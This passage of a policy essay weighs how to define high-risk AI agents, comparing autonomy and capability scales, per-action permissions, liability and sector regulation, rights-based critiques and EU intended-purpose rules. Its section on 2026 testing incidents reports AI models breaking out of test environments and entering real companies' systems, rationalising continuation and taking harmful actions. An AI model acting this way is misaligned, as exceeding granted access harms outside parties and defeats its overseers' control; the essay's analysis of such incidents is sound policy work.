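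Critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July with support from both parties. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that Anthropic's draft bill sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. The court would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public, but it wouldn't have to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than FRONTIER on companies' security and on models that escape containment.

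Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the bar for using it can't be so high that nobody ever does. He said the thresholds came from California law and were probably due for review, and that the company would revise the wording that overrides state laws. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and rejects Cimino's comparison with emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. He argues that those are ordinary dangers, whereas nobody can reverse a permanent loss of control, so the government should block first and argue in court afterwards.

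Mowshowitz has the better argument on timing, because an imminent risk leaves little time for a full hearing. A short block followed by a prompt hearing would still protect companies against abuse of the power. Either way, the power would cover only a small part of the highest-risk class. It would not cover a repeat of Robodebt, which involved no weapon, cyberattack or escaped model.

### The 2026 testing incidents

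Tests that went wrong provide the most direct evidence that capable agents can be dangerous even when their assigned work is not. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, with no person stepping in.

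Anthropic first described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after a longer investigation it judged the behaviour misaligned. The models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they took harmful actions to complete their tasks. One recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. Another stopped when it realised the systems were real, but it continued in most reruns from the same point.

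Other developers had similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions OpenAI's 21 July disclosure that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. A configuration error doesn't explain every case. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

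The models in Anthropic's four incidents were dangerous because of their skill, their access and the hours they worked unsupervised. None of them was ranking job applicants, deciding benefits or running a plant, so a list of uses, an effects test or a risk graph would have given no reason to put them in the highest-risk class.

The circumstances were unusual, however, because the models had been told to attack a target and the testers had left out the cybersecurity safeguards that come with released models. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. The incidents are therefore stronger evidence for strictly containing capable models during testing than for requiring a licence for every office agent.

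They partly support Cohen and colleagues. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not warned of misalignment this severe, which fits Cohen and colleagues' doubts about testing. But Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempt to conceal what had happened. The problem also reappeared in a later simulation of one exercise, where Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because this time the models were right when they said they were in a simulation.

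### Simple systems and changeable settings

Critics point to Robodebt as proof that very simple software can do grave harm. Supporters can reply that autonomy and capability are one good reason to class an agent as highest-risk, but need not be the only one. Mitchell and colleagues themselves treat inaccuracy and unfairness as risks at every level of autonomy. The reply is reasonable, but supporters who make it give up the claim that autonomy and capability alone should decide.

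Which systems a law covers also depends on whether it measures autonomy, capability or both. Michigan's fraud system could accuse people with no staff involved, so it would rank high on autonomy but low on any scale of capability. A law that required both would exclude it, while a law based only on autonomy would cover it but would also cover every unattended script that sorts invoices.

The other objection is that a deployer can change an agent's autonomy in its settings. An employer might buy an agent that must ask before each payment, then turn off that requirement a week later. The difference between levels can also be slight. Feng and colleagues consider the risks similar for a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself and a level 4 agent that can do so after one simple approval.

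Their certificate partly solves this, because it sets a maximum level and lapses when the agent's tools or environment change. A developer could also lock the higher settings. But if the authority classifies each agent by the highest level its settings allow, most general-purpose agents will count as highest-risk, including those used only to sort receipts. If the authority goes by the current setting instead, it has to know when somebody changes the setting.

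Deployers can change an agent's autonomy more easily than its capability. New tools can extend what any model can do, but no setting gives a weak model the skills of a strong one. Capability is therefore a better basis for duties on the company that trains the model. Autonomy is better handled through conditions of use, such as a rule that a deployer may not turn off approval for payments without a new assessment.

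### How autonomy and capability sort the four agents

The scores below are estimates. The first column of numbers uses Feng and colleagues' levels, and the others use Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales.

| Agent | User's role | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office agent | 1 to 5, by setting | 2 to 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Waterworks agent | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
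| Benefits agent | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Hiring agent | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Judged by capability, the office agent is the main candidate for the highest-risk class, even when it is only sorting receipts. It can plan, run code and spend money, and a user can let it do all three unsupervised. The other tests include it only when it is given a sensitive task.

The waterworks agent scores high because it acts alone on physical equipment. Its autonomy score would be the same if it watered a golf course, so only its efficacy score reflects the danger to the town.

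The benefits agent falls in the middle on this view. Comparing an application with income records takes little skill, so a supporter who cares mainly about advanced planning would leave the agent out of the highest-risk group, even though it can cut off a family's income.

The hiring agent and the benefits agent are at the same level on the scale of user roles, because the recruiter and the caseworker both get involved only when the agent hands them something. The recruiter sees every proposal, while the caseworker sees only the cases the agent refers, and the five levels don't record that difference.

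## The view that actions, not agents, should be classified

An autonomy level applies to everything an agent does. The benefits agent has the same level when it opens an income record as when it stops a payment, though only stopping a payment can leave a family without rent money. Supporters of classifying actions would require approval before the agent stops a payment but let it open records without asking.

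### One agent, many kinds of action

The appeal of classifying actions is clearest for an office agent, which might open forty emails, rename a folder of receipts, pay an invoice and delete a mailbox in one morning. If the law classifies the whole agent as highest-risk, someone has to supervise even the renaming. Otherwise, the agent can delete the mailbox unsupervised. A rule about actions can require supervision for the deletion but not the renaming. The provider also doesn't have to predict what users will ask for, because the rule applies when the agent tries to act.

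Kandikatla and Radeljić take the more common approach of matching the form of oversight to the use, such as loan approval or patient scheduling. In one of their examples, however, oversight varies within a single use. Software alone processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials, but a person takes over when it is unclear how serious the effect was. Someone who classifies actions would want oversight to vary this way within every use.

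China's policy on agents, the Implementation Opinions of May 2026, makes a similar division. According to Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026), it separates decisions that only the user may make, decisions an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and decisions an agent may make alone. The policy site Geopolitechs reports that users also keep the right to know and the final say. If "user" means whoever gives the agent its task, the benefits agent's user is the welfare office, and giving the office the final say does little for the family.

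### Sorting actions by what they do

Singapore's guidance for organisations lists factors for sorting actions by risk, including whether an action is easy to reverse, whether the agent can see sensitive data and how much error the field tolerates. The government launched the guidance on 22 January 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, and IMDA expanded it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. A rule that classifies actions can use these factors along with the size of the effect and the number of people it reaches.

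Reversibility can be hard to judge. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can move, with one that emails people outside the organisation. It also warns that a change may be hard to reverse once it creates an obligation, such as a contract. Reversibility also depends on timing. Restoring a stopped benefit undoes most of the harm only if it happens before the recipient's rent is due.

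The other properties cover risks that reversibility misses. Reading a medical file changes nothing that could be reversed, but if the file leaks, nobody can make an outsider forget what it contained. A message to 5,000 candidates uses the same tool as a message to one, with a longer list of addresses.

The table applies these properties to actions the four test agents might take. The last column is a suggestion, not a rule from any of the frameworks.

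| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Effect | People affected | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort receipts | Yes, in seconds | Trivial | Hardly anyone | Allow |
| Read an income record | Not if the data leak | Small | One household | Allow and log |
| Stop a benefit | Only before bills fall due | Large | One household | Ask a caseworker |
| Message 5,000 candidates | No | Small | 5,000 | Ask once for the batch |
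| Adjust chlorine within the safe range | Mostly | Small | A whole town | Allow within fixed limits |
| Switch off disinfection | Not for those who have drunk the water | Very large | A whole town | Block |

It seems better to classify an action by its worst property than by the sum or average of its properties. Stopping a benefit, for example, affects only one household, and in an average that small number would partly hide how badly it affects that household.

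### Turning classes into permissions

IMDA recommends requiring human approval for four kinds of action: those with high stakes, those that can't be reversed, those that are unusual for the agent (such as a delivery route twice as long as the median), and those the user has chosen to control (such as any purchase above a set amount). For the riskiest actions, the reviewer may have to write down a reason before approving or rejecting.

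Organisations should enforce these limits outside the model where they can. A model may disregard an instruction not to delete files, but an access control stops the delete tool from running. IMDA also suggests refusing any action that has no approval policy or whose approver is unreachable. That default suits an office better than a water treatment plant, where refusing to raise the chlorine dose can itself be dangerous.

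For example, Dayos, the automation company whose agent resets passwords, sorted each type of support ticket by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets alone. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it finds the cause and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

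OpenAI's browser agent Operator similarly asked users to confirm actions with real consequences, required them to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

The name of a tool is often not enough to classify an action. In Tencent's CodeBuddy, a developer can approve a type of command in advance, such as one that fetches documentation from a website. If a later command follows the same pattern but also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can prompt the developer for approval again.

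An organisation can also relax a requirement as evidence comes in. By the 3/T rule, if reviewers check 300 independent actions and find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. This bound holds only if the reviewers notice errors. A 1% bound may be good enough for resetting passwords, but for stopping benefits it would still allow up to one wrongful stop in every hundred.

### What agents do in practice

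Requiring a person's approval only for serious actions saves time if serious actions are rare. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents and used its model Claude to classify them. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

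The 73% is an upper bound. When Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Some of the remaining calls may have had a reviewer further along in a customer's own system, where Anthropic couldn't see them. The two percentages also don't show whether people were involved in the irreversible actions, which are so few that all of them could be among the 27% of calls without a person.

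The 0.8% figure also has limits. It covers one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering. Agents that make more calls per task count for more. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests. Claude also judged each call without seeing the full sequence of calls, and a change to a benefits database could look reversible because somebody could change the entry back.

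Risk also doesn't closely follow reversibility. On a ten-point scale, Claude gave an average risk of 4.4 to calls that retrieved patients' medical records and 2.2 to calls that traded cryptocurrency for profit, though a trade is much harder to reverse. Anthropic treats the scores as useful for comparing actions, not as exact measurements.

People seem to stop approving every action as they gain experience with an agent. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic concludes that a law requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its data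 support it for software. They support it less well for welfare decisions, because a caseworker can't test a refusal the way a programmer can run code to see whether it works.

The mix of actions is also changing. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 publicly available tools built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse it, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of these tools supported medium-stakes work such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions were growing fast. Because the figures count downloads, they don't measure what agents do with the tools after developers install them.

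A bigger problem for this view is that about 45% of downloads were of general-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or a whole computer. The purpose of a money-transfer tool is clear, but a mouse click may turn a page or confirm a payment. To classify the click, the permission system has to interpret what is on the screen. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, lets its classifier inspect the user's files when more context is needed before allowing a command. Cursor also ran the same cases repeatedly and found that when the results were inconsistent, such as when the classifier allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, the usual cause was an unclear rule or prompt.

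### The time that review takes

Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a person needs 20 seconds to review each one. Reviewing them all would take about 11 hours. If only irreversible actions need review, and they make up 0.8% of the total, as in Anthropic's sample, the person would review 16 actions in just over five minutes.

The sorting won't be perfect, though. If the software misses 5% of the irreversible actions and wrongly flags 2% of the others, the reviewer sees about 55 actions a day, including 40 harmless ones, and needs 18 minutes to check them. That is still very little time, but the software also lets through about 290 unreviewed irreversible actions a year.

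For some agents the serious share is much larger. If the benefits agent looks up five records before each decision, its 2,000 actions include about 333 decisions. Twenty seconds is too short to review a decision properly, and at ten minutes each they would take 55 hours. If only stops and refusals need approval, and they make up one in ten decisions, review time falls tenfold to five and a half hours, but the office still needs a reviewer for most of the day.

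### When small actions add up

A rule that classifies each action separately can allow every step towards a serious harm. Suppose the hiring agent scores 5,000 men and 5,000 women, and the recruiter interviews the top tenth. Anyone can correct a score, and one score rarely matters much. Now suppose the agent marks every woman down by a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the ordinary differences between applicants. If men and women are equally qualified and their scores follow a bell curve, 587 men and 413 women get interviews instead of 500 of each. A recruiter who checked the scores one by one would probably see nothing wrong.

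Harm can also come from combining different actions. An agent may have permission to read customer files, compress them and upload files to a partner's website, and doing all three can cause a data breach. IMDA describes how one invented inventory figure could lead an agent to order far too much or too little at later steps. The actions of different agents can also combine to cause harm. Stein says many financial agents could withdraw money at once and cause a bank run, but considers such risks mostly theoretical so far.

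Supporters can reply by limiting totals as well as single actions. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent for its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources specifies which employee records the agent may use and caps the combined bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms, so the agent can't get around the cap by splitting a large payment into small ones. However, the cap doesn't prevent the agent from underpaying one employee and overpaying another by the same amount.

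A cap on stopped benefits would similarly limit how many families one fault could affect before someone investigated. But the cap works only if the office wants a limit. The Australian government intended Robodebt to send out debt notices in large numbers and could have set the cap high.

A rule can cover combinations of actions by taking account of what the agent has already done. An agent that has read customer files might need approval for any upload during the rest of the session, even if uploads normally need none. IMDA already recommends mapping how untrusted data could move through a system, and the same map could show where sensitive data might leave it, although this approach covers only routes that somebody has thought of.

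Comparing men's and women's results in batches is the better way to deal with biased rankings, but it needs a lot of applicants. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap in the example at the usual 5% significance level, a reviewer would need results for about 1,160 men and 1,160 women. A small employer may never have that many, though a provider could pool results from its customers. The reviewer also has to know each applicant's sex, which the employer may not have recorded. By the time the batch is large enough, applicants rejected early on will already have missed out on interviews.

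These replies defend much of the view, but they depend on knowing what the agent is used for. Someone has to know that an agent is hiring people before deciding to compare its results for men and women, and nobody would run that comparison on an agent that processes receipts. Classifying actions therefore works better alongside a list of sensitive uses than in place of one.

### How the action test sorts the four agents

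The benefits agent may read records and refer cases freely, but a caseworker has to approve each decision to stop benefits, so the agent can't run as designed. Grants need a limit too, because a family may later have to repay a mistaken grant. An authority could check these permissions before launch without judging everything else the agent does.

This test imposes almost no requirements on the hiring agent unless the law adds a duty to review results in batches. The recruiter already approves the agent's proposals, and each ranking is minor and easy to change.

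The waterworks agent may adjust pumps and dosing within fixed limits, since nobody could approve each change around the clock. It needs human approval to take a pump out of service, and a separate controller should block it from switching off disinfection.

This view assigns a risk class to each action an office agent takes, not to the agent as a whole. The agent may sort receipts without asking, but it needs approval to delete a mailbox or make a payment above a set amount. Ranking job applicants is harder to detect, because the agent may use the same command to sort a spreadsheet of applicants as it does to sort receipts.

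## The view that there should be no such category

Even under a rule about single actions, someone has to decide which actions are serious. Two groups reject such rankings altogether. Supporters of liability and sector law think ordinary law already deals with harmful agents, so a special class would mostly hold back useful agents. Defenders of fundamental rights think a special class protects too few people, because people affected by agents outside it get weaker protection for rights that everyone has.

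### Holding firms to the outcome

An employer that turns women away because of their sex breaks equality law whether a manager or an agent drew up the shortlist. Banks and hospitals likewise have to answer for unfair loans and wrong doses. Supporters of liability would let firms choose their own tools and make them pay for any harm. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argued more generally in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that the law can deal with problems as they appear. He made an exception where there is a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, which leaves room for a small highest-risk class if somebody can make that case.

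Liability is least needed when the firm that runs the agent also bears the loss. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) warns that agents fail unpredictably, citing one that ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Whoever paid for the stock had good reason to fix that agent or switch it off without a regulator getting involved. The hiring agent is different because the rejected candidate bears the loss.

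Critics of a special class also complain that it duplicates existing law. A bank that uses an agent to assess loans must already follow financial, consumer credit, data protection and equality law. The legal scholar Ebers (2024), in work supported by the technology industry group CCIA Europe, criticises the AI Act for duplicating regulatory burdens and failing to weigh risks against benefits. But he wants high-risk categories based on better evidence and doesn't ask to abolish them. The Act reduces the overlap for banks by having financial regulators supervise their AI.

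### Britain's sector regulators

Britain has come close to putting this view into practice. In a 2023 white paper, the government asked existing regulators to apply five broad principles, including fairness and accountability, to AI in their own fields, and declined to create a single AI regulator. This approach is attractive because existing regulators already know their fields. For example, a drinking-water inspector knows how chlorine behaves.

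The approach looks strongest in finance. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sets outcomes that firms must achieve and holds senior managers personally responsible for them. Reed and colleagues infer from the FCA's published approach that it would probably not let a firm blame its AI, although the FCA's 2026 Mills Review left the question to a later liability reform.

Coverage is thinner elsewhere. Ofcom, the communications regulator, could investigate whether the platform X had protected its users from illegal AI-generated images, but not how the standalone Grok service created them. Employers don't need a licence to hire, so no sector regulator watches the hiring agent, which leaves only the bodies that enforce equality and data protection law across the economy. Guidance is also late: in July 2026, the FCA, Ofcom and the data protection regulator were still researching or consulting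 on autonomous AI.

### The American case against state AI laws

In the United States, the argument is mostly about whether states may regulate AI at all. In his executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), President Trump objected that fifty sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups, and that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders. He also argued that Colorado's 2024 ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false results to avoid treating protected groups unequally.

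The complaint about fifty sets of rules is an argument for one national rule, and a national highest-risk class would satisfy it. The complaint about Colorado was weak when applied to hiring. The 2024 act, which the state has since replaced, required reasonable care to avoid discrimination, not equal results. A ranking of candidates is also a judgement, so it can't be true or false in the way a date can.

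The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains a more direct objection to a special class. It recommends that Congress create no new AI rulemaking body and rely on existing regulators with expertise in each subject. It would also stop states from unduly burdening the use of AI for anything that is lawful without it. States would still enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, and decide how their own governments use AI. A state could therefore still restrict an agent that decides who receives state benefits.

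None of this had become law by late November 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the order set up a task force to sue states and withheld some broadband money from those with "onerous" AI laws. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to override state law.

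Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave rules for deployers alone, so a state could still regulate an employer that uses a hiring agent. In November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, called for a version that would also preserve state laws that give people stronger protection. Democrats will hold the House majority from January, which makes a broad override of state law less likely.

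### One rejected applicant

Liability works only if a victim notices the harm, proves what caused it and finds somebody able to pay. The hiring agent described earlier marks every woman down by a fifth of a standard deviation, so that 587 of 5,000 men and 413 of 5,000 women get interviews. The other 4,587 women receive polite rejections that don't tell them they were marked down.

Rejected job applicants usually have little reason to suspect that nobody read their application. Derek Mobley, who sued the software company Workday in 2023, had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform without success. One rejection arrived before two in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that nobody had read the application. Under the AI Act, employers will have to tell candidates when they use a high-risk system to help decide about them, but that duty exists only because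 the Act has a high-risk category.

Even if she does suspect bias, the chance that the markdown kept her from an interview is only about 1.9%. Without it, 500 women would have had interviews, so it kept out 87 of the 4,587 who didn't get one. That chance is far below the "more likely than not" standard that civil courts usually require. Her own score could show whether she was one of the 87, but the employer or the provider holds it.

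Discrimination law makes this easier. In the EU, once an applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that it didn't discriminate. The totals would be enough here, since women got interviews at only 70% of the men's rate, and US guidelines from 1978 treat anything under 80% as a warning sign. But she doesn't have the totals either. In Galina Meister's case in 2012, the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although refusing to disclose any information may count against the employer.

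The employer can probably pay, but the provider might be a start-up that has since closed. The White House proposal to stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful conduct could protect the company behind the model. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software and ease the burden of proof in technically complex cases. They could help people poisoned by a faulty waterworks agent, because they compensate for death, injury, and damage to property or data, but they don't cover discrimination alone.

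These obstacles compound. Suppose that one in 20 of the 87 women suspects bias, one in five of those sues, and half of those who sue win. The employer pays for one in 200 of the harms. If each lost interview is worth €2,000 on average, the women lose €174,000 between them and the employer can expect to pay €870. It therefore has little reason to look for the bias.

Supporters of liability can point to group lawsuits, which make a single discovery far more expensive for the employer. These lawsuits can be slow. In Mobley's case, the court did not let other applicants aged 40 and over join until May 2025, and then only provisionally. Workday denies discriminating. A public agency could demand the totals without waiting for a complaint, but whether it does depends on its priorities. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases that rest on unequal results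 alone. Yazgan (2026), whose case studies include recruitment algorithms, finds that the EU and US frameworks both leave gaps in enforcement and redress.

A very large accident raises the opposite difficulty, because everyone notices it but nobody can pay for the damage. The American legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes, while the firm can still pay. This would help more with a dangerous laboratory model than with a biased shortlist.

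### When nobody has both knowledge and control

Liability and sector regulation are based on the assumption that a firm can foresee the risks of its technology, control them, and explain what went wrong. Reed and colleagues tested that assumption against the AI Act and British rules on online platforms, data protection and finance, and concluded that autonomous agents undermine it. For example, an employer that uses an agent in hiring knows the vacancy and the candidates but not the model's weaknesses. The model's developer knows only some of those weaknesses and nothing about the vacancy. A supplier may keep a fault confidential or be unaware of it, and some faults appear only when two suppliers' products interact.

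Investigating a failure afterwards also becomes less useful. A regulator normally looks for the cause so that the whole industry can guard against it. But an agent may act differently when someone repeats the same case, and its explanation of what it did may be false, so the regulator learns little from one failure about the next. Firms also have a reason not to monitor closely. Reed and colleagues point out that close monitoring produces evidence of what a firm knew, which can make that firm easier to punish than one that barely checked.

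A strict duty to achieve an outcome doesn't always avoid these problems. The reason for a failure shouldn't matter under such a duty, but regulators often go easier on firms that followed official guidance, which reduces the duty to something like due diligence. Little such guidance exists yet for agents. Agents built on similar models might also adopt the same strategy at several banks at once, without any agreement between the banks, and unsettle the market even though no single firm caused it.

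Microsoft helped fund this work, which is a legal analysis and doesn't measure how often supervision fails. Reed and colleagues think the existing tools still suit agents, and they criticise the AI Act's categories as both too broad and too narrow. They don't argue for a highest-risk class, but they do propose large changes. They would bring AI suppliers under the rules of their customers' industries, expect an agent to perform at least as well as a person, and have supervisors watch agents while they run, almost certainly with the help of other AI systems. Anyone who defends sector law on those terms has accepted real-time oversight, which is half of what a highest-risk class would require.

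### Rights for everyone, against every system

In early 2021, shortly before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, Fanny Hidvégi, Daniel Leufer and Estelle Massé argued against basing AI regulation on risk in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, written for the digital rights group Access Now. They accept that risk assessment suits a company judging dangers to its own operations, but they object to letting the company weigh those operations against other people's rights, especially since it gains by playing the danger down. In their view, people's rights apply whatever the level of risk.

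They also expected tiers to miss some harms. Software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph systematically misclassifies trans people, though it seems trivial to most people. Hidvégi and her co-authors therefore wanted a human rights impact assessment for every system, public or private. Anyone who wanted to develop or use a system would have to show that it violated nobody's rights. Some uses, such as mass biometric surveillance, would be illegal whatever the safeguards.

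The Act that followed banned some uses but kept the tiers. Leufer and Hidvegi argue in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* that this departure from the GDPR's approach weakens human rights protection. Gardhouse and colleagues confirm that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. Almost none of them therefore cover an agent that screens tenants. Even for high-risk systems, providers may accept some remaining risk. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) compares this to money-laundering rules, under which firms keep files for inspectors to check, and contrasts it with environmental assessments, which require a public decision before a project starts.

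The complaint that risk tiers turn rights into quantities is only partly right. Judges routinely weigh most rights against other interests, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits that are necessary and proportionate. People should worry about who does the weighing, because a company, unlike a court, has a product to sell. Pavlidis (2026) answers the critics in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-based Approach to Technological Governance* by treating rights as legal thresholds that trigger the Act's duties.

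A low tier also does not remove a person's other rights. FPF's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay* explains that Article 22 of the GDPR still covers fully automated decisions with serious effects when the AI Act offers no specific protection, and that the rest of the GDPR covers other uses of personal data. The rejected tenant can rely on these rules if she finds out that software was involved.

### Who would check every system?

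If every AI system must have an impact assessment, someone has to read each one. Suppose a country has 50,000 AI systems in use and an independent expert needs five working days for each. Then 100 experts working 220 days a year would need more than 11 years for the first round, and many of the systems would have changed by then. The same experts could examine the 1,000 most worrying systems in 50 working days. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that governments already struggle to provide the expertise and money needed to supervise agents.

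Data protection authorities are also short of staff. The GDPR covers a bakery's customer list as well as a national welfare database, but no authority inspects both with equal care. Officials have to choose which cases to pursue, and an unpublished order of priorities is harder to challenge than a published list.

Checking in advance also has limits that more staff wouldn't remove. Ződi (2024), in *The EU AI Act*, expects people to discover AI's effects on most rights afterwards, case by case and by trial and error. That supports the case for liability, but Reed and colleagues expect agents to make it harder to learn from cases.

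The rights campaigners have conceded part of the point. Hidvégi and her co-authors allowed that a risk assessment could follow the impact assessment and determine its consequences, and they asked for clear criteria for a "significant effect". Later in 2021, 115 organisations signed a statement that Access Now had helped to draft. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* records that they asked for a more flexible approach to risk and did not demand that the approach be removed. Access Now still objects to keeping the high-risk category small for companies' convenience. That objection is compatible with a highest-risk class, as long as every other system gets at least a brief check and the people it affects can demand a fuller one.

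## Can a general-purpose agent be classified before it has a task?

Any check of an AI system's risk has to begin with what the system is for. A hiring agent ranks candidates, but an office agent has no task until a user gives it one, and the next user may give it a different one. EU law still requires the provider to decide the agent's risk class before selling it. Some people would treat such an agent as high-risk from the start. Others would let whoever gives the agent a task classify it, or would stop classifying by purpose.

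### The purpose on paper

Under the EU AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its documents, including the "specific context and conditions of use". The Act treats "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose.

These definitions suit a product with one job. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a borderline case involving an agent with many jobs, and they think the Act doesn't settle it. A provider says its agent is meant only for unlisted uses, but customers use it for listed ones. The provider's description might be enough to keep the agent out of the high-risk category, or the authorities might be allowed to consider how customers actually use it.

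In paragraph 12 of the general principles in its draft guidelines, the European Commission proposes to treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly usable and doesn't consistently limit it or exclude those uses. This would apply particularly where the system is capable of such uses and anyone could have foreseen them. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough to exclude a use that the provider's examples or advertising promote.

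Gardhouse and colleagues welcome this as "much-needed clarity", but it is still a draft, and a provider could challenge it in court. The Act defines purpose by what the provider intends, and the Commission would count a foreseeable use as intended if the provider says nothing about it. A provider might argue that a foreseeable use it never had in mind is misuse, which the Act excludes from the intended purpose. The Commission's reading still seems fairer for a product marketed as able to do everything.

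### One office agent, three brochures

Suppose that the provider of the office agent tries out three sets of sales material for the same software.

In version one, the company's website advertises the agent as "an assistant for any office task", and neither the contract nor the instructions exclude any use. The agent can rank job applicants, and it is easy to foresee that somebody will ask it to. On the Commission's reading, it is high-risk even if nobody at the company considered its use in hiring.

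For version two, the company's lawyers add a clause to the terms of service that forbids every use listed in Annex III. The website still features a florist who used the agent to pick five interviewees from 80 applicants. The agent remains high-risk because the advertising contradicts the clause. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* warns providers of workplace assistants that exclusions in a contract won't protect them without "coherent operational substance".

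In version three, the company sells the agent for bookkeeping, correspondence and diaries. The advertisements, instructions, contract and technical documents all describe those uses and explicitly exclude recruitment and the other listed uses, so this agent is not high-risk.

All three versions use the same model, tools and code. The Commission asks for limits that are clear, concrete and consistent across the documents, but paragraph 12 doesn't require the software to enforce them. The version three agent may therefore rank applicants as readily as the version one agent if a user asks.

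Providers have good reason to choose version three. According to the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, studies for the Commission's 2021 impact assessment put the first-year cost of compliance at €216,000 to €319,000 for one product from a firm of 50 people. Some of the duties also make little sense without a task. The provider of a high-risk system has to state the system's accuracy in its instructions, which requires a standard for what counts as correct. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that even an agent with a known job, such as allocating scarce housing assistance, may have to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, with no single correct decision. The provider of an office agent would have to state an accuracy figure for jobs it can't list in advance.

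If most providers choose version three, paragraph 12 will work mainly as a rule about honest advertising. That has some value, because it stops a company from attracting customers with a use it disowns in the small print. But it won't put many office agents in the high-risk category.

### When a customer gives it a listed task

A shop with twelve employees buys the version three agent and has it rank applicants anyway. Under Article 25 of the Act, a customer who changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one takes on the same duties. The shop would have to write technical documentation, set up a quality management system and assess the conformity of software it didn't build.

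The original company then stops being the provider of that system, but it normally has to help the new provider. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law of July, it must hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. None of this applies if the company "clearly specified" that its system was not to become high-risk.

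The exclusion in version three therefore keeps the agent out of the high-risk category and frees the company from helping a customer who ignores the exclusion. That is partly fair, since the shop went against the instructions. But the rejected applicants now depend on a shop that can't inspect the model and has no right under this rule to the test results.

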